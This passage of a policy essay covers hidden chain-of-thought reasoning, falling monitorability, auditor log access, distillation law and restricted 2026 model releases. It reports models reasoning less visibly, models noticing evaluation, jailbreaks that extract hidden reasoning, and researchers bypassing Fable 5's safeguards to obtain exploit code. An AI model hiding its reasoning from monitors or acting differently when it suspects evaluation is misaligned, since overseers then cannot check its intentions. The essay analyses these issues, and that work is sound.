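Developers have found the same trend in their own models. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网科技, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in Astra's monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. It bases this prediction on how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, both of which it describes as imperfect measures. AISI still considers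 monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to conceal, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Astra's decline in monitorability is a problem for the argument that hiding chains of thought protects monitoring, because OpenAI was already withholding its hosted models' raw reasoning from customers when it happened. Hiding may have prevented a worse decline, since it relieves the pressure to tidy up the text, but it cannot make a model write down steps it no longer needs to write. If this trend continues, the traces may also become less useful to competitors, which would weaken that reason for hiding them.

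### What customers and researchers lose

Customers pay for hidden reasoning that they cannot read. When OpenAI released o1, it suggested that developers allow around 25,000 tokens for this reasoning. If a prompt used that many and the answer took 500, the customer would be unable to read about 98 per cent of the output they were billed for. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that developers who paid for o1's reasoning did not at first receive even the summary that ChatGPT users saw.

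The cost may bother customers less than losing information that would help them fix their prompts. Willison, who builds software on these models, called the policy "a big step backwards" because it hid key details of how the model had handled a complex prompt. If an assistant misreads a contract, its chain of thought might show which clause it misunderstood, and the developer could rewrite the prompt. A summary from the provider helps less, because the customer can't compare it with the original.

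Researchers have a more serious complaint, because they need the raw text to check OpenAI's claims about monitorability. OpenAI describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that its systems are safe enough. OpenAI itself needed this kind of access to study other companies' models. For its December 2025 study, it compared its own models with external models that give access to their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It could not have run the same comparison on a model that supplied only summaries, which is all that independent researchers get from OpenAI's hosted models.

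In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed the newly released Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors had asked developers in the 2025 paper to measure monitorability and publish the results. OpenAI did report the decline in Astra's monitorability, but the public depends on the company to measure it and to disclose the result when it is unflattering.

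*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) explains why that dependence could be dangerous. A few dozen people inside a company may end up judging whether its most powerful systems are safe, while under commercial pressure and with strong motives to believe they are. Kokotajlo wants companies to give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to the models they use internally, and estimates that measures of this kind would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety claims. The essay is mainly about secret models rather than secret traces, but a researcher who can query a model without reading its reasoning has to judge its intentions from its behaviour, and would pass a model that behaved well for bad reasons.

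OpenAI also had a commercial motive for hiding o1's reasoning. Its stated reasons all favour the same policy, so the policy doesn't show which mattered most. A company's other decisions are better evidence. One that cared only about monitoring would have no reason to withhold full traces from researchers who don't compete with it, and could publicly promise never to train its models to make their reasoning look acceptable. OpenAI's record is mixed. It publishes research on monitorability, including results that reflect badly on its own models, but it exposes raw reasoning in its open-weight gpt-oss and not in the hosted models that rivals would pay to copy. I would not call the safety argument a pretext on this evidence, but it has certainly suited OpenAI's commercial interests.

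### Who should not see a trace

Each reason for secrecy applies to different readers. The copying argument applies to competitors and to anyone who might pass traces on to them. A hospital that wants to know why a model suggested a drug is not a competitor, but providers hide traces from it too because they cannot reliably tell which customers would use them to train other models. A provider could make an exception for customers whose identity it had verified and who had agreed not to train on the text. The risk of copying is no reason to refuse an auditor who has no stake in a rival and can keep the traces secure.

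Dangerous material in a chain of thought is a reason to hide the passages that contain it from almost everyone, not just competitors. That reason doesn't extend to harmless traces, such as one about a tax return. A provider could screen traces as it screens answers, though some harmful text would get through. Researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities may need to read the passages that the public should not see.

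Whether someone may see private material in a trace depends on whose information it is. In the earlier example, the shop may read its own refund limit, but the shopper may not. A user who typed in a medical history learns nothing secret when the trace repeats it.

Of the three reasons for hiding traces, only monitoring justifies withholding a harmless trace from an honest customer. It applies to readers whose reactions would push the developer to clean up the text, mainly the general public. A few auditors reading in confidence would exert much less pressure. So there is a fair case for hiding raw reasoning from the public and a strong one for hiding it from competitors, but none of the three reasons justifies hiding every trace from everyone outside the company.

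### Logs that auditors can read

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes a compromise in which providers would log the full reasoning traces of high-risk applications and auditors could read them on request. Developers would also have to disclose whether a model does some of its reasoning without producing text, and whether they had trained the reasoning steps directly, since either could make the log a poor guide to what the model did. Caparelli Piochi suggests adding these rules to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and argues that they need no research breakthrough. The proposal does not settle who would hold the logs, who would count as an auditor or how to protect the people whose data the logs contain.

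The company that runs the model is the natural holder of its chains of thought, because it already has the unencrypted text. That company is the developer on the developer's own API, but Amazon on Bedrock. Amazon can keep the traffic for only 30 days, and an investigation might easily start after that. Caparelli Piochi observes that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and that nobody systematically keeps the traces scattered across them. The model's host might have the reasoning while the customer's software has the record of what the agent did, so an auditor would need both.

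A company that holds its own logs could also choose which ones to show auditors. Auditors could reduce this risk by drawing their own samples from logs that the company could not secretly alter. An independent archive would remove the conflict of interest, but it would hold an enormous number of traces that a distiller could steal all at once. A possible compromise is for the customer to keep the encrypted copy of the reasoning that some providers already send, while the provider keeps the key. An auditor would then need both to cooperate, though a customer with something to hide could delete its copy.

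*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from July 2026 about access to models more generally, gives some idea of who might qualify. It lists independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, academic laboratories and possibly government institutes such as AISI, but not the public or rival developers. One participant in the comments notes that the EU's code of practice already expects evaluators to get versions of models with minimal safeguards. Another reports that OpenAI gave METR such access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Elsewhere, evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill, which makes it harder for them to criticise those companies. One participant even thought that METR should keep quiet about any special access so that other organisations would not pester the companies for the same. A workable rule would give qualified auditors a right to the logs, bar them from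 working for competing developers, require them to secure what they read and leave them free to publish their conclusions.

Even a trustworthy auditor would read other people's conversations. Prompts contain source code, legal advice and medical histories, and the chain of thought may add guesses that the user never sees, for example that someone asking about symptoms is probably pregnant. Keeping logs only for high-risk applications would reduce how much is stored, but those applications, such as medicine and hiring, often handle the most sensitive data. Providers could remove names, delete logs after a fixed period and record each time an auditor opened one. But removing too much would make the logs less useful as evidence, since the auditor may need to know which personal detail changed the model's decision.

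Auditors can avoid most of the privacy problem by writing the prompts themselves and reading the resulting traces. AISI already does something like this in its pre-release tests. But models increasingly recognise tests. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, according to 凤凰网科技, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Logs from real use would show how a model reasons with actual customers, so auditors have good reason to want some, perhaps a small random sample and the full record after a serious incident.

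Outside audits could also give companies a reason to train their models not to write alarming sentences, which is the problem that hiding chains of thought was meant to solve. A regulator would create that incentive by fining companies for such sentences in their logs. Penalties should therefore depend on what a system did, and on whether its developer concealed training that made the reasoning less informative. A company that logged alarming reasoning, reported it and stopped the action should not be worse off than one whose logs contained nothing alarming.

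## The case for acting against fraudulent access and leaving distillation lawful

Gating access and hiding chains of thought make hosted models worse for honest customers to stop a small number of distillers. A narrower policy would punish fraudulent access, such as opening accounts under false names or coming back through a reseller after a ban, but leave people free to train one model on another's outputs. Sokhansanj defended this policy in July 2026. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, and Helen Toner, the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, hold similar views, though they disagree about how serious the threat is and what the law already forbids.

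### An ordinary technique with an alarming name

In *The distillation panic*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert first objects to the term "distillation attack", calling it "horrible". Some Chinese companies disguised their identities and tried to make models reveal reasoning that the API was not meant to return. Lambert would call this jailbreaking or abuse. Calling it distillation may lead lawmakers who know little about the field to conclude that distillation itself is close to a crime.

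Distillation is common. According to Lambert, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models relied heavily on distillation from Chinese open-weight models, and the Allen Institute's Olmo models relied on distillation from a mix of open and closed models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered "Partly." Developers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but developers have rarely enforced those terms. Before the recent Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent instance of a developer restricting corporate accounts for distillation.

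It can also be hard to say which models count as distilled. Suppose a team uses OpenAI's API to write training examples for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. The team then runs the small model on a huge collection of documents and trains a new model from scratch on the results. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from OpenAI's but doesn't answer. Enforcing a law against distillation would require an answer, while enforcing a law against false accounts would only require establishing how the team got access to the API.

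Lambert worries most about open models. No bill is likely to ban them outright, but legal uncertainty could frighten American universities and small companies away from Chinese open-weight models, which have no immediate substitute. Lambert also repeats the investor Kevin Xu's suggestion that companies dependent on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off might make them stronger in the long run. This is speculation, and Lambert still wants developers to be able to stop the abuse.

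Toner (2026) takes the threat more seriously. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, given in April, Toner said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to advance their own research, but doubted that it was the main reason they kept up. Toner also warned against policies that addressed distillation but neglected other threats, such as the theft of model weights and the loss of research secrets, which can be as short as a sentence that an employee takes to another company.

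Several such losses had already happened. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023. Linwei Ding took confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips, and his conviction in January 2026 was the first under the Economic Espionage Act to involve AI. About two weeks before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. A company that moved its security staff from these problems to distillation could lose more as a result.

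Toner discusses distillation as one of several threats to intellectual property. Sokhansanj denies that distillation takes any intellectual property in the first place.

### What American law reaches

Copyright is the easiest claim to dismiss. A distiller never sees the model's code, so it cannot copy that code. It does copy the model's replies, but American law does not recognize an AI system as an author and protects AI-generated text only when a person has contributed enough to it. Sokhansanj argues that giving developers copyright in replies would let them control what customers do with text the developers did not write.

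A copyright claim would also embarrass the companies making it. They trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, sometimes in possible breach of websites' terms, and they face copyright suits as a result. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* answers this charge of hypocrisy by arguing that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government's interest in national security does not depend on how well those developers have behaved. That is a reasonable defence of sanctions, but it does not strengthen the copyright claim.

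Patents cover inventions, and a distiller can learn from a model's replies without using any patented method that produced them. The leading developers have not claimed infringement.

Trade secrets are a harder question. Federal law protects valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A model's ordinary replies go to anyone with an account, so it is hard to call them secret. A developer's best argument is that a distiller with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more about the model than any real customer could.

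In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a similar argument to proceed. The defendants had collected life insurance quotes from a website on a massive scale. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the defendants had allegedly obtained enough of the underlying database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj thinks distillation falls outside this precedent because the insurance case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. A model generates each reply on request, so it has no stored table of replies for a distiller to copy.

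Toner is less sure that trade secret law is irrelevant. Toner says distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. A customer who agrees not to train a competing model and then trains one has broken the agreement, and the provider can close the account or sue. The claim is little use against a distiller that the provider can't identify or bring before a court. When a reseller holds the account, the distiller may never have agreed to the terms at all. Sokhansanj also objects to treating every breach of terms as theft, because theft would then mean whatever a company put in its contract.

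The remaining claim comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in an official database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database even though he misused it. The same reasoning protects a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a model on the replies in breach of the terms.

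A distiller that comes back under another name after the provider has cut it off may be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Liability is less clear for a Chinese company that a provider has not banned individually but excludes in its terms because of where the company is based, since *Van Buren* left open whether a limit on access counts if it appears only in a contract.

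Using false credentials may break other laws too. CNAS suggests wire fraud, and possibly money laundering for those who handle the payments. But offenders are hard to catch. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for its hosted OpenAI models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. According to Just Security, criminal indictments of people in China would probably be difficult to enforce under any statute.

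### Recovered reasoning and trade secrets

Sokhansanj's trade secret analysis would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, records of an agent's actions or the probabilities of individual tokens. In July, Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this. But CNAS had already reported in June that Google had detected a campaign of over 100,000 prompts designed to extract chains of thought, although this doesn't prove that the campaign succeeded.

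The analysis can no longer rely on that assumption after the disclosures of recovered reasoning in August and September 2026. Zhou (2026) adds in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that in October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract reasoning traces from Claude. Anthropic responded by preventing users from altering the conversation history and by isolating its models from one another more strictly.

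A hidden trace looks much more like a trade secret than an answer does. The provider sends customers only a summary or an encrypted copy, which is good evidence that it takes reasonable measures to keep the trace secret. The trace is also valuable partly because rivals don't have it. Federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a trade secret, which could cover using a false account. Recovering the trace may also help support a CFAA claim, because the decision in *Van Buren* depended on whether the user had entered a part of the computer that was off limits, and raw reasoning is off limits to every customer.

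A developer would still have a lot to prove in a trade secret claim. The law permits reverse engineering, and a distiller could argue that clever prompting qualifies. The developer would have to show that the text was the model's real reasoning and not a plausible imitation. It would also need evidence against a particular company, because a demonstration that hidden reasoning can leak doesn't show who has taken any. If the developer knew about the weakness and didn't fix it, a court might doubt that its precautions were reasonable.

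None of this makes it a trade secret violation to train on ordinary answers, so Sokhansanj's main conclusion still holds. But the developers now have a plausible claim over raw reasoning, and it could go further than a claim about access. The CFAA targets whoever accesses the computer. A laboratory that buys a file of saved traces from a reseller may never have touched the provider's servers, but trade secret law can apply to a buyer who knows the seller obtained the secret improperly. If the file contained only ordinary answers, the buyer might not be liable under either law. I think this is the most serious gap in a policy that acts only against fraudulent access.

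### NSTM-4 and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum called NSTM-4. In it, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, Newsday reported. He objected mostly to their methods. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memorandum's references to tens of thousands of proxy accounts and to jailbreaking that exposed proprietary information. Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models, so the White House's position is closer to Lambert's than the rhetoric about theft suggests.

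NSTM-4 imposed no penalties. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it committed the administration to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. But Zhou found that by mid-October the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation.

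The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 8283, on 22 April. It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a milder bill that members of both parties proposed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance for countering distillation attacks.

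H.R. 8283 would require the government to investigate which foreign entities are distilling American models without authorisation and which are selling them fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the distillers. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the querying does any of the following:

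- gets round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms of service that forbid the use of outputs to train another model.

The bill's clause on terms of service does not require fraud. If a Canadian start-up opened an account in its own name, paid for its usage and trained a model on Claude's replies in breach of the terms, that would be a model extraction attack. The start-up would also become an "entity of concern", because the bill gives that label to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only to companies tied to countries of concern such as China and Russia. An American start-up that did the same would not receive the label.

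Whether a foreign company risked federal sanctions would therefore depend partly on developers' contracts, which developers can rewrite whenever they like. SUN Media, a Taiwanese outlet, reported in July that critics of this part of the bill want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, since it might otherwise depend on accusations from the company's competitors. Without the clause on terms of service and the word "contractual" in the clause on access controls, the bill would come close to the policy that Sokhansanj recommends.

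The bill also allows officials to infer a user's purpose from the volume and timing of requests, their focus on particular capabilities, and the coordinated use of several accounts. A large software company testing a product could fit much of that description, though it could presumably show what the product was.

### Sanctions

The sanctions in H.R. 8283 are optional. The committee that decides on additions to the Entity List would have to vote on each company the government identified after its initial assessment, but it could vote no. The president could block a company's American property but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because a president who must impose sanctions cannot offer to withhold them in return for an end to the campaigns.

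The administration already has discretion over the Entity List and has so far chosen to wait. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had listed no company over distillation, and a month later Hansen was still calling for such listings.

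A listing might do less than its supporters expect. CNAS points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat a hosted model's answers as subject to its rules, so an American platform might still be free to serve a listed company. Listing also does not stop a company from building models. The bureau listed Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, in January 2025, and Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November 2026.

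CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order would first freeze the assets of resellers involved in known campaigns and bar American platforms from serving named Chinese developers. If the developers carried on, they would also face full blocking sanctions. Just Security proposes a similar escalation and admits that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

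Imposing blocking sanctions on developers would also cause the problem that Lambert fears. Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that they would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions on resellers would mostly avoid this because resellers have no models of their own for anyone to build on. Sokhansanj accepts that sanctions have a place but expects them to work better as punishment or diplomacy than as a way to stop distillation.

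### Sharing information between competitors

A distiller that Anthropic bans can move to OpenAI or Google, and each company sees only its own part of the campaign. The companies could share information about suspicious accounts, payment methods and network addresses. But because they are competitors, exchanging information or agreeing on whom to refuse could create antitrust risk. Toner reports hearing privately that companies' lawyers advise them to limit this cooperation.

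The risk of losing an antitrust case is probably small. Courts would weigh the benefits of the cooperation against any harm to competition, and Just Security expects narrow exchanges of security information to pass. But the uncertainty is enough to slow companies down. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry by announcing that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress enacted an exemption the following year, but its latest extension ran only to 30 September 2026. CNAS says distillation also fits that exemption poorly, because it abuses a commercial service without malware or a network intrusion.

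Sokhansanj, Toner and CNAS all want the government to clarify the position, and the Law Reform Institute has formally asked the two agencies for guidance. CNAS also wants the agencies to address the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers and their customers' messages. It suggests that companies share account details and hashed prompts, but not the prompts themselves. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same prompt produces the same code, so two companies could tell that they had both received it without showing each other what the customer wrote.

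Guidance should also limit what companies do with this information. If the three largest developers shared a blocklist, a small American company that one of them wrongly suspected could lose access to all three. The company might also be a competitor, which would give them a commercial reason to exclude it. Sokhansanj asks for a "targeted" safe harbour, which should cover evidence of false identities and evasion but not an agreement to refuse everyone who trains models.

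### How much evidence to wait for

Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST to study distillation before the government adopts stronger measures. IAPS and CNAS reply that companies' own defences are not enough and that waiting does harm. IAPS wants a "precautionary" response regardless of distillation's current effect, partly because the Chinese military is interested in DeepSeek's models. CNAS argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, and that other Chinese developers can then obtain those gains by distilling the resulting models.

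CNAS also doubts that anyone could measure the effect precisely. The obvious experiment would be to train a Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the government could wait indefinitely for that experiment. Sokhansanj's questions for CAISI are easier to answer. They include whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would help a user just as much. CNAS itself recommends smaller controlled experiments.

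The claim that private defences are insufficient has become less certain since CNAS made it in June. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese developers. An unnamed person familiar with Zhipu's plans said that increasingly effective safeguards were partly why its next flagship model was late. This evidence is thin and shows only a delay, but it suggests that companies can make distillation harder without new sanctions.

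The amount of evidence needed should depend on the measure. Antitrust guidance needs less because it costs little and the agencies can withdraw it if it goes wrong. Sanctioning a reseller should require proof that it sold fraudulent access, but not that the access improved anyone's model. Sokhansanj's demand for evidence is persuasive for blocking a major Chinese developer or giving American developers a new property right in their models' outputs, because those measures would do more damage if distillation turned out to matter little.

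Both sides accept that much distillation is legitimate, and both want companies to share signs of abuse, the government to help trace proxy networks, and prosecutors to pursue fraud. Since Anthropic does not sell Claude to Chinese companies, a Chinese distiller generally has to hide who it is or go through someone else. Action against fraudulent access would therefore cover the campaigns that Anthropic reported, without any new law on distillation. The two sides still disagree about foreign companies that break the terms under their own names, and about what should happen to a model trained on replies obtained by fraud.

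## The case for open access to models and their outputs

The blogger vrypan argues that providers have no right to impose terms of service against training on a model's replies, and that hosted models should be open to every paying customer, like other infrastructure. On that view, a foreign company that trains on the replies under its own name, and breaks only those terms, does nothing wrong. Other critics argue that open-weight models make restrictions on hosted ones pointless, that restrictions give too much power to a few firms and the government that supervises them, and that other countries come to depend on access that the US government can withdraw. Developers and the US government restricted several releases in 2026, so there is now some evidence on these claims.

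### Customers who have paid

vrypan's comparison is with the telephone network. Telephone companies spent enormous sums on their networks and recovered the money by charging for calls. But they became common carriers, businesses that provide a neutral service, and could not decide who made lawful calls or what services others built on their lines. vrypan wants AI providers to charge whatever the market will bear and then leave customers free to use the replies for any lawful purpose, including training a competing model. Developers built their models from centuries of public science, literature and software, vrypan argues, so they deserve payment for running them but not control over the results.

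vrypan accepts that token prices would probably rise, because a provider that sold below cost would be subsidising its future competitors. But even the full cost of producing a reply may be far less than the reply is worth to a rival. A telephone call doesn't help the caller build a telephone network, whereas a saved reply can help train another model. At Ord's 1,000 tokens per reply, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would come to 16 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price the replies would cost $640,000, a little over 1 per cent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

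If such replies saved a rival tens of millions of dollars, the provider would have to raise its prices many times over to share in the gain, and a hospital buying the same tokens would pay the higher price too. The provider could avoid charging the hospital more by selling a separate, more expensive licence for training, but it would then be deciding what customers may do with their replies, which is what vrypan wants to stop. Leicht adds in *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, that developers will struggle to recover their research costs if someone distils each model within six months. This argument depends on the evidence that distillation copies much of a model's capability, which people dispute.

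A full duty to serve would also move some decisions about whom to serve from companies to the government. Anthropic could turn away Chinese companies only if the law forbade the sale, and those companies would not have needed false accounts. The case for common carriage is strongest for a customer who wants to train a small, specialised model on honestly bought replies, because the provider loses little.

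### Open-weight models and the value of a delay

People who are refused access by Anthropic can look for an open-weight model that does the same job. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, expects one to match Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An American ban on such a model would achieve little unless China banned it too, because criminals could still download it. Lambert also doubts that hosted models are secure in the meantime. A group of Discord users gained access to Mythos when only a few selected partners were supposed to have it. Lambert argues that the only coherent policy for a truly dangerous capability is to keep it off any API that people can query.

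The report that led to the June shutdown supports part of this argument. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, the version of Mythos for general use, and got it to write code exploiting a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable did not prevent anyone from obtaining that exploit.

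The best reply is that restricting access can be useful even if it lasts only a few months. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, a more capable model released later cannot exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first organisations with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It also admitted that verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. The delay therefore helps only to the extent that the flaws get fixed, and it would help less with a danger that has no quick fix.

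In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) argues that open-weight models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing or review logs across the billions of devices that need protection from attacks. People can run and inspect these models on their own machines, whereas a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model cannot protect every device. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models. Stout answers that Linux copied many functions of Windows and still became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing. But Linux's programmers wrote their own code, so the comparison doesn't fully answer Ball's objection if a free model is good partly because its developer distilled an expensive one.

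Stout would still police access to hosted models, while leaving open-weight models alone, because the owner of an API can probably prevent abuse at the lowest cost. Open weights weaken the case for access controls meant to deny a capability permanently, but they are compatible with controls that catch fraud or give defenders a head start.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic made the first of these releases in early April, when it gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose the organisations itself, arguing that defenders should be able to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the additions. Anthropic said that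 a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners an attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

OpenAI followed on 7 May with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model with looser safeguards for security work, which it offered to a small group of vetted teams. Days earlier, according to The Machine Herald (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's restrictions as "fear-based marketing". Claw Times describes three levels of access, with OpenAI deciding who qualified for each. Most customers had the ordinary GPT-5.5, while verified defenders could use it with safeguards better suited to tasks such as analysing malware. Defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber to test their own systems by attacking them.

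In June the US government began choosing customers too. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic then shut off both because of the export order of 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get access to them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not specify the concern.

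Two weeks later Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, all American, and that an annex to Lutnick's letter named them. Their foreign employees could also use the model. A Reuters story carried by Hiru News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, cited an unnamed source who said many were already Glasswing partners. GovConWire relayed a report that the Commerce Department had not disclosed its criteria. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for American and foreign partners.

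OpenAI similarly restricted access to GPT-5.6, but without a compulsory order. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company released the model on 26 June to about 20 partners approved by the US government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used milder wording, saying that the company had limited the release at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The restriction covered even versions with the normal safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Versions with relaxed safeguards also went only to approved organisations. On 8 July, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release after further testing by CAISI.

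The public versions of Fable and GPT-5.6 were therefore back or newly available within three weeks. The versions with fewer safeguards have stayed restricted for longer. When Anthropic released its 5.2 models in November, anyone could use Fable, but organisations that wanted Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply through Anthropic's verification programmes.

### Who gets to choose

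Critics have objected to both companies and the government controlling access to models. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that in April Anthropic, a private company, decided alone how to release a model that could reportedly attack every major operating system and web browser. Its choice looked reasonable, but no regulator could have required it, and another company might choose differently. After Lutnick's letter of 26 June, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected to the government's role, telling Reuters, "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded."

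Coleman has particular reason to worry about the government's power over Anthropic, because the government and the company were already in conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist. A government that can suspend a company's best product without published criteria could use that power to settle other disputes. There is no proof that it did so in June, but outsiders had little evidence to rule it out. Around the same time, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

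Restrictions can also harm the people they are meant to protect. BitsMinds summarises an open letter in which 76 cybersecurity professionals told Lutnick that the June order had taken the best models away from defenders.

Removing access controls would leave this concentration of power in place, though, because a developer that hosts its own model would still hold the weights, set the price and decide whether to release the model at all. Publishing the weights would spread power more widely, but nobody could undo the release if the model turned out to be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this point.

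Just Security would instead give a public regulator a defined power over releases. Developers could train and test models freely, but they would have to let the regulator test a model before making it widely available, much as financial regulators put banks through stress tests. The regulator could stop a release only if the model crossed a threshold set in advance. California's SB 53 already sets such a threshold, based on foreseeable harm of at least 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it only requires companies to report how they are addressing the risk. The proposed system would give the government more power than it had before June, but less discretion in how to use it.

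### Countries on the wrong side of the gate

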